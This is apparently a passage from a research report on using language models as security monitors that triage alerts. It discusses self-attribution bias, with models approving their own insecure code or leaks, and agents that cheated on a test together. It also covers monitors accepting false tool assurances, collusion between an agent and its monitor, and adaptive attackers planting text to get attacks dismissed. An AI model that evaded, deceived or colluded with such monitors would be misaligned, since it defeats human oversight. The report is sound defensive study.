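Models that make similar mistakes also tend to approve each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

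All nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for each model's accuracy. Shared errors may explain the entire result, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. The result doesn't show that the judges recognised or favoured related models.

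Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by keeping the action the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, they asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. Sometimes a model rated the action in a new conversation, and sometimes in the same conversation in which it had just produced the action, either within the same response or in the next one.

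In a coding test, models told working code from broken code almost perfectly when they rated it in a new conversation. AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working piece of code above a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next response, and 0.89 within the same response. The models overrated their broken code more than their working code, so requiring a higher rating would not restore the lost accuracy.

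The effect was sometimes much larger. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code if they had just written it themselves in response to a planted instruction. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the model more time to reason did not consistently help.

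Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias occurred when the action appeared in the model's own turns in the conversation, and in the coding tests it mostly disappeared when another model had produced the action. An organisation that tests a self-reviewing agent on prepared examples could therefore miss the problem. Reviewing each action in a new conversation largely avoids the bias.

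Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an investigation with dozens of steps is unknown. Leniency does not explain every failure of self-review. On ALERT-BENCH, most of Self-Refine's changes reversed its own earlier closures, whereas a lenient reviewer would have kept them.

Earlier reports of self-preference probably exaggerated it. When a judge prefers its own bad answer to a better one, the reason may be that the question is hard for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. In one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answer an average 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitute.

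Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The same objection does not apply to Khullar and colleagues' result, because changing only an action's place in the conversation does not change how hard the action is to judge.

Some self-preference remained after the control, and in one family, Qwen2.5, it grew with model size. On the same dataset, the excess was roughly zero or negative for the three smallest models, 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but when their answers were wrong, the stronger models were more likely to stick with them. That study did not use the substitute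 answers, so question difficulty may explain part of its result.

### Trusting another tool's assurances

A monitor can also make mistakes by accepting another program's report without checking it. In a SOC, a second model might read "source address belongs to the company VPN" in the first model's summary and not look the address up. This is a form of persuasion, like the false explanations attackers write into records, except that the misleading text comes from a tool the organisation trusts.

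Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this in software auditing. They gave language models C or C++ functions, along with notes from a program that analyses code, and asked whether each function had a security flaw. Some notes were true. Others contained false information, either that a necessary safety check was present or that an existing check was missing. A careful reader could refute the false notes from the code.

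False assurances did much more harm than false warnings. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. Among seven other models from four companies, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

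The models' written answers suggest why. DeepSeek's model disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to verify each note, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually catch a false assurance, but during an audit it often did not check. However, refuting an assurance means establishing that something is absent, which is harder than finding something that is there. For some functions, the model refuted only part of the false assurances.

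Human analysts showed the same asymmetry in Bono's phishing trial. The asymmetry is a particular problem in triage because most alerts are benign. Most of the notes that a second monitor reads will therefore be true assurances, and it will rarely be penalised for accepting them.

Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in the first set of functions, but the gain in a second set was only 7 or 8 points and not statistically significant. Verifying the notes in a separate step worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% for DeepSeek's model. For a model from Alibaba, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

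In the code-auditing study, the model could see the whole function and check every note against the code. In triage, a second monitor that reads "no related activity found" would have to repeat the search to check it, and might not have access to the logs. The effect could therefore be larger in triage than in this study, but nobody has measured it there.

### What collusion would require

Economists have studied dishonest supervision for decades. In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) treats an organisation as a chain of people with different interests and argues that coalitions among them can greatly reduce supervision and communication.

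Suppose a worker would gain £10,000 if nobody reported a fault, and the supervisor would earn a £2,000 bonus for reporting it. Any bribe between those two amounts leaves both better off than an honest report would. The employer can remove the temptation by raising the bonus above £10,000, but this makes honest supervision expensive.

Besides a shared gain, the two need to communicate so that one can make the offer and the other can understand it. Each also needs some reason to expect the other to keep the bargain, since the supervisor could take the bribe and report the fault anyway. People solve this problem through threats, reputation or the prospect of future deals.

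AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Outside attacker and a company's triage model | Company's own agent and its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A shared gain | None that is obvious | Possible, if training or performance targets reward both when work goes ahead |
| Communication | The attacker can write to some fields but normally sees no reply | The agent's reports reach the monitor, and the agent often learns the verdict |
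| A way to keep the bargain | None, if the model has no memory of earlier cases | Possible, if they deal with each other repeatedly and have memory |

An outside attacker therefore has little to offer a triage model and little need for its cooperation, since convincing it that an attack is harmless achieves the same result. The company's own agent is a more plausible partner, particularly if the monitor is a copy of the same model. Two copies tend to respond alike to the same situation, so they might protect each other without agreeing to. Khullar and colleagues attribute this worry to other researchers, and think the bias in their own experiments probably has other causes.

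Training can accidentally reward an agent and its monitor for the same outcome. For example, a company might train its agent to finish tasks and train the monitor not to interrupt tasks that turn out well. Both are then rewarded whenever the monitor approves something and nobody notices any harm. Since wrong approvals often go unnoticed, the monitor could learn to approve too much. Although the company would be no safer than if the two were colluding, this would not be collusion, because the monitor would be equally lenient with an agent it had not monitored before.

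Collusion might not need explicit communication. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated sellers whose software learned by trial and error what price to charge. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and prices later climbed back. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that language models also set high prices in a simulated market.

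Cooperation was unusually easy to learn in those markets. Each seller could see the other's price, met the same rival repeatedly, and earned more when prices stayed high. A monitor in a SOC usually earns no profit, and its model does not change from one verdict to the next. The pricing results are a good reason to be careful about training an agent and its monitor together, but they are weak evidence about whether two already trained models would collude when a company connects them.

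*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three basic ways that groups of AI systems can fail, along with failure to coordinate and conflict. The concern is reasonable, but very little of the evidence comes from security monitoring. The triage experiments described above did not test whether a monitor would cooperate with the system it watched. The agents that OpenAI lost control of in 2026 exchanged messages while cheating on a test, which shows that agents doing a task can coordinate. However, they were all taking the same test, and none of them was supposed to be monitoring the others.

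If collusion did happen, it could take two forms. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what they found from one who accepts payment to stop looking. An AI monitor that misreported would have retrieved damaging evidence and approved the action anyway, while one that had stopped looking would have made few searches. Neither pattern would prove collusion, because honest models also investigate too little or misjudge what they find, as in ALERT-BENCH.

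### The case that coordination is unlikely

A company can make it difficult for an agent and its monitor to coordinate by using a different model as the monitor, giving it a separate conversation, and keeping no memory that both can write to. The agent then can't rely on the monitor to reason as it does, it can't get a reply to a proposal, and neither can reward or punish the other later. To collude, two unrelated models would have to arrive at the same unspoken plan, and each would have to act on it without knowing whether the other would.

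Research on human organisations supports part of this argument. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), an economic model of people who evaluate each other's work, assumes that they do not collude, which it calls plausible when they work remotely and interact only through formal reports. If they can talk but can't pay each other, it suggests that simple changes to their contracts may be enough to prevent collusion, such as penalising evaluations that match the evaluated person's private information too closely. Side payments make the problem more serious because a worker can then bribe the evaluator.

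AI systems have no bank accounts by default, but an agent with wide permissions could reward another system by producing outcomes it was trained to pursue, such as marking its tasks as complete. Few SOCs fully separate the monitor from the agent. The monitor has to read the agent's reports, and the agent usually finds out whether an action went ahead. Long-running agents also keep notes, and notes that both systems can edit would give them a shared memory. The argument that coordination is hard is therefore strong when the monitor is carefully separated, but weaker when two agents share a workspace.

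Khullar and colleagues tested models that were very unlikely to be scheming, yet the models approved their own harmful actions in ways that looked like collusion. An investigator who finds a monitor repeatedly approving an agent's bad work should therefore test for leniency, shared errors and persuasion before concluding that the two are colluding.

Buying the agent and its monitor from different vendors makes it much harder for them to collude, but does much less to prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. An agent and monitor from different vendors may still both mistake the same outside address for the payroll provider's.

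## Limiting and testing the model's authority to close alerts

A second model often misses the same attacks as the first, so a security team also needs to limit the harm one wrong verdict can do. Most ways of doing this take analysts' time. To judge whether a safeguard is worth that time, the team has to measure how many attacks its model misses with and without it.

### Alerts the model may not close

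The simplest limit is a fixed rule that takes some decisions away from the model. The complete pipeline that Canale recommends works in four steps:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the isolated space it should run in, go straight to analysts.
2. The detectors combine the other signals into a risk score from 0 to 1 for each account, machine or service. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go to analysts, and the model never sees them.
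3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts.
4. An alert closes only if Gemini 4 answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. Otherwise it goes to an analyst.

In the theft of the accountant's account, four suspicious signals weighted 0.5 each would bring the risk to 0.94. An analyst would then see the alert no matter how convincing the intruder's stated reason was.

Over three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Fixed rules sent 102 of those 127 to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so the verdict affected only the other 25. Even a model that closed every alert left to it would have lost at most 20% of the detected attacks. In the simpler design described earlier, where the model judged every alert, Gemini 4 lost 31% and the smaller flash-lite lost 44%.

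These limits added little work for analysts in the simulation. When Canale let Gemini 4 judge every alert from the same detectors without these limits, it left 3.3 false alarms a day and missed four attacks. With the limits, it left about 6 a day and missed none. At ten minutes per false alarm, the extra reading takes less than half an hour a day. But attacks are far more common in the simulation than on a real network. If they were a thousand times rarer, analysts would read roughly 3,000 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught.

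The rule has to run outside the model, because a model that applies a rule correctly once may misapply it to the next case. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that had to block large refunds unless a manager had approved them. Some models correctly released an approved refund and then released a similar one that had not been approved. One model's summary incorrectly stated that a manager had approved both refunds.

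Software that enforces a written policy avoids this problem, but it stops only what the policy forbids. *NOMOS* (2026) converts policies into code that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. In tests with planted instructions, very few of the attacker's actions got through. The policy allowed one action that sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named.

A risk threshold has a similar gap. If an attacker works slowly enough to keep the risk score below 0.9, the model still decides whether to close the alert. A team can partly fix this with rules based on what is at stake, such as sending every alert about payroll or administrator accounts to a person, but it then has to review all the false alarms about those accounts too.

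Fixed rules can also settle the easy cases. *ClawSentry* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, rates the use of a dangerous tool on stored passwords as critical without calling a model. It normally rates a simple read of an ordinary working file as low risk. Rules that close alerts need more care than rules that escalate them, because an attacker who learns a closing rule can try to make an attack fit it.

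### Requiring evidence of innocence

Where the model may close alerts, the team can require it to have positive evidence that the activity was harmless. A search that finds nothing would not count, and an explanation the user typed would count only if a source outside the user's control confirmed it.

The invented percentages for payroll exports used earlier show the cost.

| The model closes an export if | Harmless exports sent to analysts | Thefts closed |
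|---|---|---|
| The user gave a plausible reason | 20% | 100% |
| The calendar shows a matching audit | 40% | 2% |

The stricter rule doubles the number of harmless exports that analysts read, but it catches nearly all the thefts. Fewer harmless exports would reach an analyst if the finance department entered all its audits in the calendar.

Telling a model to require evidence does not guarantee that it will. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) studied models that investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of test cases, but it also closed 17 of the 41 cases in which official investigators could not determine a cause.

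Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence that supported the conclusion in 23 solved cases and, for comparison, separately removed the same number of less important items. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 93% of cases without the key evidence and 100% without the less important items, so the key evidence made little difference to its decisions. A small model trained on cases that should close and cases that should stay open did better, closing 26% without the key evidence and 52% without the less important items. The sample is small, and some cases may have contained other evidence that was enough to support the conclusion.

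A SOC could run the same test on its triage model by taking alerts that the model closes correctly, deleting the record that shows the activity was harmless, and running the model on them again. If the model still closes most of them, it is not basing its verdicts on that record.

### A separate reviewer

Tsegai and colleagues combined a stricter standard for closing alerts with independent review in a workflow called AIDA. Three roles, all played by the same language model, share a record that they can add to but not alter:

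1. An investigator makes up to five searches and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
2. A challenger sees the proposal and the evidence but not the investigator's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
3. A judge decides, or requests another round of investigation, up to a total of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs evidence of innocence or a sufficiently complete search.

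On ALERT-BENCH, AIDA missed far fewer attack alerts than the best of the five simpler approaches, which used the same model, GPT-4.1. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published scores.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed | 91 of 225 (40.4%) | 7 of 225 (3.1%) |
| Benign alerts escalated | About 1 of 1,022 | 12 of 1,022 |
| Share of all alerts escalated | 10.8% | 18.4% |
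| Model cost per alert | 1.6 cents | 10.9 cents |

AIDA escalated 18.4% of alerts, and 218 of those 230 escalations were real attack alerts. A SOC with rarer attacks should look at the false-positive rate, which rose from about 0.1% to 1.2%. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts a day with ten from attacks, AIDA would catch about 9.7 attack alerts instead of 6.0, but raise roughly 1,170 false alarms instead of 100. Each extra attack alert caught would bring about 290 more false alarms, which would take 48 hours to read at ten minutes each. At 1,000 alerts a day, the team would get about 12 false alarms, which one analyst could read in two hours.

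The challenger and judge contributed less to the low miss rate than AIDA's design might suggest. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time in a test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

| Roles used | Attack alerts caught | Benign alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 of 54 | 5 of 246 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 of 54 | 9 of 246 | 14,589 |
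| Investigator and judge | 52 of 54 | 4 of 246 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 of 54 | 1 of 246 | 36,988 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost.)

The investigator alone caught as many attack alerts as the full workflow, at less than a fifth of the cost. Adding the other two roles reduced false alarms from five to one. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time closing a benign alert that the investigator would have escalated. Review therefore saved analysts' time but did not catch any attacks that the investigator had missed. These numbers are small, but a large SOC might still find that the extra model calls cost less than the analyst time they save.

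Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from how the investigator works. Its instructions describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and tell it to try other searches when one finds nothing. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the simpler approaches searched about as much before either decision. A team can adopt these instructions without building the rest of AIDA.

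The investigator's instructions also suited this test. They state that an alert's own text may be the only sign of a scan, and nearly all the attack alerts came from scans. Tsegai and colleagues had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network. On a second network with more varied attacks, AIDA still caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. But in the main test it missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights, and such alerts matter more than most scan alerts.

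Tsegai and colleagues report no test in which an attacker tried to deceive AIDA, so the 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. The challenger checks the investigator's claims against the retrieved records, so it would catch a maintenance window that the investigator made up. It might not catch an attacker who had written "approved maintenance" into those records. A standard that accepts evidence of innocence could even help such an attacker, unless it requires that evidence to come from a source the attacker cannot write to.

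### Spreading an attack over several alerts

A wrong closure does less harm if the same attack has raised another alert. Canale's pipeline makes another alert more likely by linking accounts, machines, services and data that appear in the same events. When one of them produces a suspicious signal, those directly linked to it also receive 40% of the signal's weight. The payroll theft might then raise separate alerts about the accountant's account, the unfamiliar laptop and the payroll folder.

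In the first three runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 alerts it reviewed that contained evidence of an attack. It still missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, because each had another alert that stayed open. Counting only closed alerts would have made this pipeline look much more dangerous than it was.

Canale then fixed the design and generated three new runs. The detectors found 128 attacks, 23 of which depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost four of those 23. Across all six runs, it lost 4 of the 255 detected attacks (1.6%), or 4 of the 48 that depended on it (8%). The 8% figure is the better guide to how far to trust the model, because the 1.6% figure mostly reflects how rarely the outcome depended on it.

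Canale also ran the adaptive attacker against this pipeline. Eight of the 25 attacks included a field the attacker could write to. The alerts for one of these closed without any added text when Canale scored it again, which left seven targets. The attacker had four rounds against each and succeeded only if every alert about the attack closed. It hid none of the seven. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the alert it was targeting, but each time another alert that contained none of the attacker's text stayed open.

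This is encouraging, but zero successes in seven tries are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The attacker was a small model that could change only its text. A better attacker would also try to avoid raising the second alert, for example by using a familiar laptop or stealing less.

Spreading evidence by linking alerts also increases false alarms. In a separate comparison, linking raised them from 11 to 19 a day and raised the number of case files that analysts opened for each detected attack from 2.2 to 4.3. Merging related alerts into one incident would save much of this reading, but the team should merge them only after the model has judged each alert separately. If the model judged the merged incident, one wrong verdict could again hide the whole attack.

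### Why stated confidence is a weak safeguard

The last step in Canale's pipeline relies on the model's stated confidence, which helps with some models. In the simpler design, requiring a confidence of 0.9 and a risk below 0.9 recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The same requirement reduced the adaptive attacker's success within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. Against Gemini 4, success within four attempts fell from 17% to 8%.

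The same check had no effect on Qwen3-4B, the small model that Canale trained. Every training example gave the confidence as 0.9, so the model learned to write 0.9 in every answer and always met the threshold. The table shows what happened when other models replaced Gemini 4 in the first three runs.

| Model judging the remaining alerts | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
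| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass of training | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, two passes of training | 10.2 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at false alarms would choose the model that lost 15 attacks. A team that retrains its model could also disable its confidence check this way without noticing, because the check would keep running normally. The team should at least look at how the stated confidences vary before relying on them.

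Even an accurate probability needs a sensible threshold. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert is worth reading if the probability that it is a real attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this threshold on older classifiers, with fixed rules in place of analysts. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to read, their ratio makes a missed attack only as bad as 100 minutes of wasted reading, and few security teams would agree with that. If a miss were as bad as 10,000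 false alarms, the threshold would be about 0.01%, the same as the base rate in the worked example, so an average alert would be just about worth reading.

A team would struggle to check probabilities that small. It would need tens of thousands of correctly labelled alerts with a score of 0.01% to confirm that the score means one attack in 10,000 alerts.

### How a reward can teach a model to close attacks

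The same arithmetic applies to training. As shown earlier, the rewards in Canale's reinforcement learning make closing pay whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. If *a* is the reward for closing a false alarm, *b* the reward for sending an attack to review and *c* the penalty for closing an attack, closing pays when:

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

This training made a fairly careful model close more attack alerts in all six runs. In two of the runs, Canale raised the penalty *c* from 1 to 5, which should have helped because it lowers the threshold from 40% to 15%. For attack types left out of the training, wrong closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

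The training method may explain why the larger penalty had so little effect. The model gives eight answers to each alert, and the method scores each answer relative to the average and spread of the group. If the eight answers to an attack alert include only closures and reviews, a larger penalty lowers the average and widens the spread in proportion, so the relative scores stay the same and the model learns nothing extra.

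The incentive is still only a possible explanation. In another run, Canale started from a less careful model that closed 27% of attack alerts, and the same training reduced this to 16%. The reward may move models towards a certain closing rate, whether they start above or below it. That would also fit the table above, where reinforcement learning reduced the losses from 15 to 4.

Bi and colleagues found that rewarding their small model only for correctly deciding whether to close an alert made it more accurate but less reliant on the evidence. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of case rose from 69% to 83%. After the training, however, removing the key evidence reduced its closures by only 16 percentage points, compared with 26 before, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

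### Designing a fair test

A triage test should count lost attack cases and false alarms as well as closed alerts. To count lost cases, it needs labels that show which alerts belong to the same attack.

The team should fix its thresholds before it sees the test data, so that it can't pick the ones that happen to give the best result. Canale set thresholds on three simulated runs, aiming for at most ten false alarms a day, and applied them unchanged to seven others. The recommended detectors found 71% of attacks, the same share as with thresholds chosen afterwards, but false alarms averaged 11 a day and exceeded the limit in four of the seven runs. A SOC whose staff can read only ten a day would have needed to aim for fewer. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend testing filters on alerts newer than the training data and reporting how performance declines over time.

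Tests should include attack types that the team did not use to build the system. Canale wrote ten new types after tuning the detection rules on sixteen others. In the first three runs, the complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17%). The drop came from the detectors, which missed those attacks before the language model was involved, so limiting the model's authority could not have prevented it.

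Held-out attacks are no longer a fair test once someone uses them to improve the system. After seeing which attacks the detectors missed, Canale added a check for unusually large data transfers, which raised detection across all types from 61% to 69%. The check is worth having, but as Canale acknowledges, the 69% is no longer a fair estimate for unfamiliar attacks. A team needs new held-out attacks after each round of improvements.

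Reports of tests with an adaptive attacker should state how many attempts the attacker had. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that fixed collections of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is, and gives its test attacker 200 attempts per case. Canale's attacker had four attempts against Gemini 4, so a finding of no successful attacks would be much weaker evidence of security in that test.

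The report should also say what the attacker learned from each attempt. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of attempts an attacker needs is roughly inversely proportional to the information in each reply. A verdict of "closed" or "open" carries at most one bit, while a written explanation can show the attacker which detail to change. A monitor therefore needs separate tests against an AI agent that can read its reasons and against an outsider who sees only whether an account still works.

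Tests should also assume that the attacker knows the fixed rules, since the rules may leak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this assumption in its test protocol and also counts how often a defence requires human approval. In a SOC, that count would show whether a safeguard appears strong only because analysts make most of its decisions.

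The number of attack cases limits what a test can show when no attack succeeds. To be 95% confident that an attacker succeeds less than 5% of the time, a team needs 59 independent targets with no success, whereas Canale had seven.

### How many closed alerts to check

Once the model is in use, analysts can reopen a random sample of the alerts it closed. If a share *q* of closed alerts hides an attack, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is:

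1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, the team has to check about 3/*q* randomly chosen closed alerts, where *q* is the fraction that hide an attack. If one closed alert in 10,000 hides an attack, the team needs about 30,000 checks. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. If analysts overlook a fifth of the attacks they review, as they did in the experiment at a European SOC, the team needs about 37,500 checks.

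In the worked example, even 30,000 checks without an attack would prove very little. Attacks make up one in 10,000 of all alerts. If they also made up one in 10,000 of the closed alerts, the model would do no better than closing alerts at random, and it would miss 99% of attack alerts while closing 99% of the queue. The model with 95% recall wrongly closes one attack alert in about every 198,000 closures, so finding one with 95% probability would take almost 600,000 checks.

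Checking the riskier closures first is more efficient. Suppose that the tenth of closed alerts with the highest risk scores contains 80% of the missed attacks (an invented figure). Missed attacks are then eight times as common in that group as among all closed alerts, so checking about 3,750 alerts from it would find as many as checking 30,000 at random. An attacker who keeps the risk score low would escape these checks, so some of the sample should still be random.

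Planting known attacks measures the miss rate with much less work. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that the model catches all 300 planted attacks is (1 − *m*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so catching all 300 is evidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With one miss, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The team already knows the right answers, so software can record the model's verdicts and remove the test alerts before they reach an analyst. Most of the work is engineers building realistic attacks.

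The bound holds only for attacks like the planted ones. After two passes of training, Canale's small model missed 2% of familiar attacks but 13% of unfamiliar ones, so a test with only familiar attacks would have missed this weakness. The 300 attacks also have to differ in ways that affect whether the model catches them, because 300 copies of one password theft with different usernames would be closer to a single test repeated 300 times.

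Planted attacks must look real to the model. If the model can find the testing schedule, it may correctly dismiss them as authorised exercises, and the team will learn nothing about how it handles real attacks. A recognisable label on test traffic would be worse, because an attacker who discovered the label could copy it to get a real attack dismissed. Some planted attacks should also come with false explanations, since a model that catches unexplained attacks may still accept a plausible excuse.

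A team that can spare one analyst for an hour a day can check about 2,200 closed alerts a year. If it picked them all at random and found no attacks, it could rule out only attack rates above roughly one in 730 closures, and that limit is far too high to be useful. Most of the hour is better spent on high-risk closures and on the planted attacks that the model missed. A few random checks are still worthwhile because they can reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant.
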